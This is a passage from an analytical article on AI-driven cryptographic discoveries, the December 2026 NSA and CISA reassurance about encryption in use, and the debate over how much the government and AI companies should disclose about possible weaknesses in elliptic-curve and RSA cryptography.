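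The two weeks of private review went less well. Rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and messaging apps, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of the research, felt obliged to say publicly that major cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Private review was sensible, since a mistaken claim would have done more harm. But Anthropic could have announced at the start, without revealing any details, that its findings didn't endanger any system in use.

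### The discovery that nobody has published

The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office wrote in a joint statement on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The next day, according to CNA, the White House said its AI task force and the companies had repeated this assessment.

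The NSA's warning came two days after Anthropic's papers, but a US official said it was about a different discovery, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times printed as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't say which companies had made that discovery. The official's account is consistent with the NSA's advice, which referred to more than one company and left the lattice standards unchanged (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Cryptographers therefore can't use Anthropic's papers to check the government's reassurance.

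The warning was most likely about elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which protects much of the world's web traffic. Experts told the *Journal* that the warning seemed to show AI increasing the risk to it. The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It didn't say that anyone had broken them, and the instruction is weak evidence that anyone had, because the NSA's current rules for those systems already disallow these methods.

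It is less clear whether RSA, another old and common method, is affected. The NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He called the matter "a big deal", Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* reports. He may have been simplifying, because quantum computers threaten both methods, but a hospital deciding what to replace first would get different advice from him and the NSA.

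The blogger Wang (2026) proposes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the discovery is new only to the public. He suspects that the NSA knew of an expensive attack on the smaller elliptic curves and is warning people now because AI can find it too. He points out that in 2015 the NSA dropped a 256-bit curve from its approved list but kept a 384-bit one, and advised suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so.

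If he were right, the NSA would have kept a weakness in most people's encryption secret for over a decade, with far more at stake than with EternalBlue. But he has no direct evidence, and there are more ordinary explanations. The 2015 list set one level of protection for everything up to Top Secret, and the NSA already required the larger curve for Top Secret information. The agency also said at the time that it was giving the advice because of the threat from quantum computers. The timing of the new warning may be partly due to a deadline, because new equipment for national security systems has to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

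Some mathematicians are also suspicious of the companies. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noticed that AI companies had published many mathematical results but almost nothing on encryption, and thought they were probably hiding such work or selling it to the government, according to a *Times* report summarised in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. The December statement confirms that companies had told the government something they hadn't told the public, but it doesn't show that they sold it or wanted it kept for spying. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly urged everyone to move to the new standards as soon as possible, which would be odd if they wanted to keep an attack useful.

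The government's assessment comes from three offices working with the companies that made the discoveries. No outside group has publicly reviewed the evidence, so it isn't known whether outside cryptographers agree. The statement rules out only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread", so it would still be true if an attack worked today but cost $50 million per key. An attack at that price wouldn't endanger shoppers, but a foreign intelligence service might pay it to read an embassy's messages. The statement would also be true if a cheap attack were two years away, although CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later.

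The agencies told people how to protect themselves without saying what was wrong, which resembles the middle option in the 2017 charter. There is a good case for doing so here, because replacing an encryption method takes years and publishing the attack now would give it to everyone before most people could switch. But the calculation about rediscovery by others applies to mathematical flaws too. The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for more than a decade at a time when few people were looking for it. Several companies now have models that can do this work, and foreign developers may not be far behind.

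The government could say more at little risk. If it named the affected family of methods, attackers would learn hardly anything they haven't already guessed from the advice, and a hospital would learn whether RSA is a safe stopgap. The companies could also publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic did for its Glasswing reports. When the details come out, cryptographers could confirm which findings the government had seen in December 2026 and judge whether its reassurance was fair.
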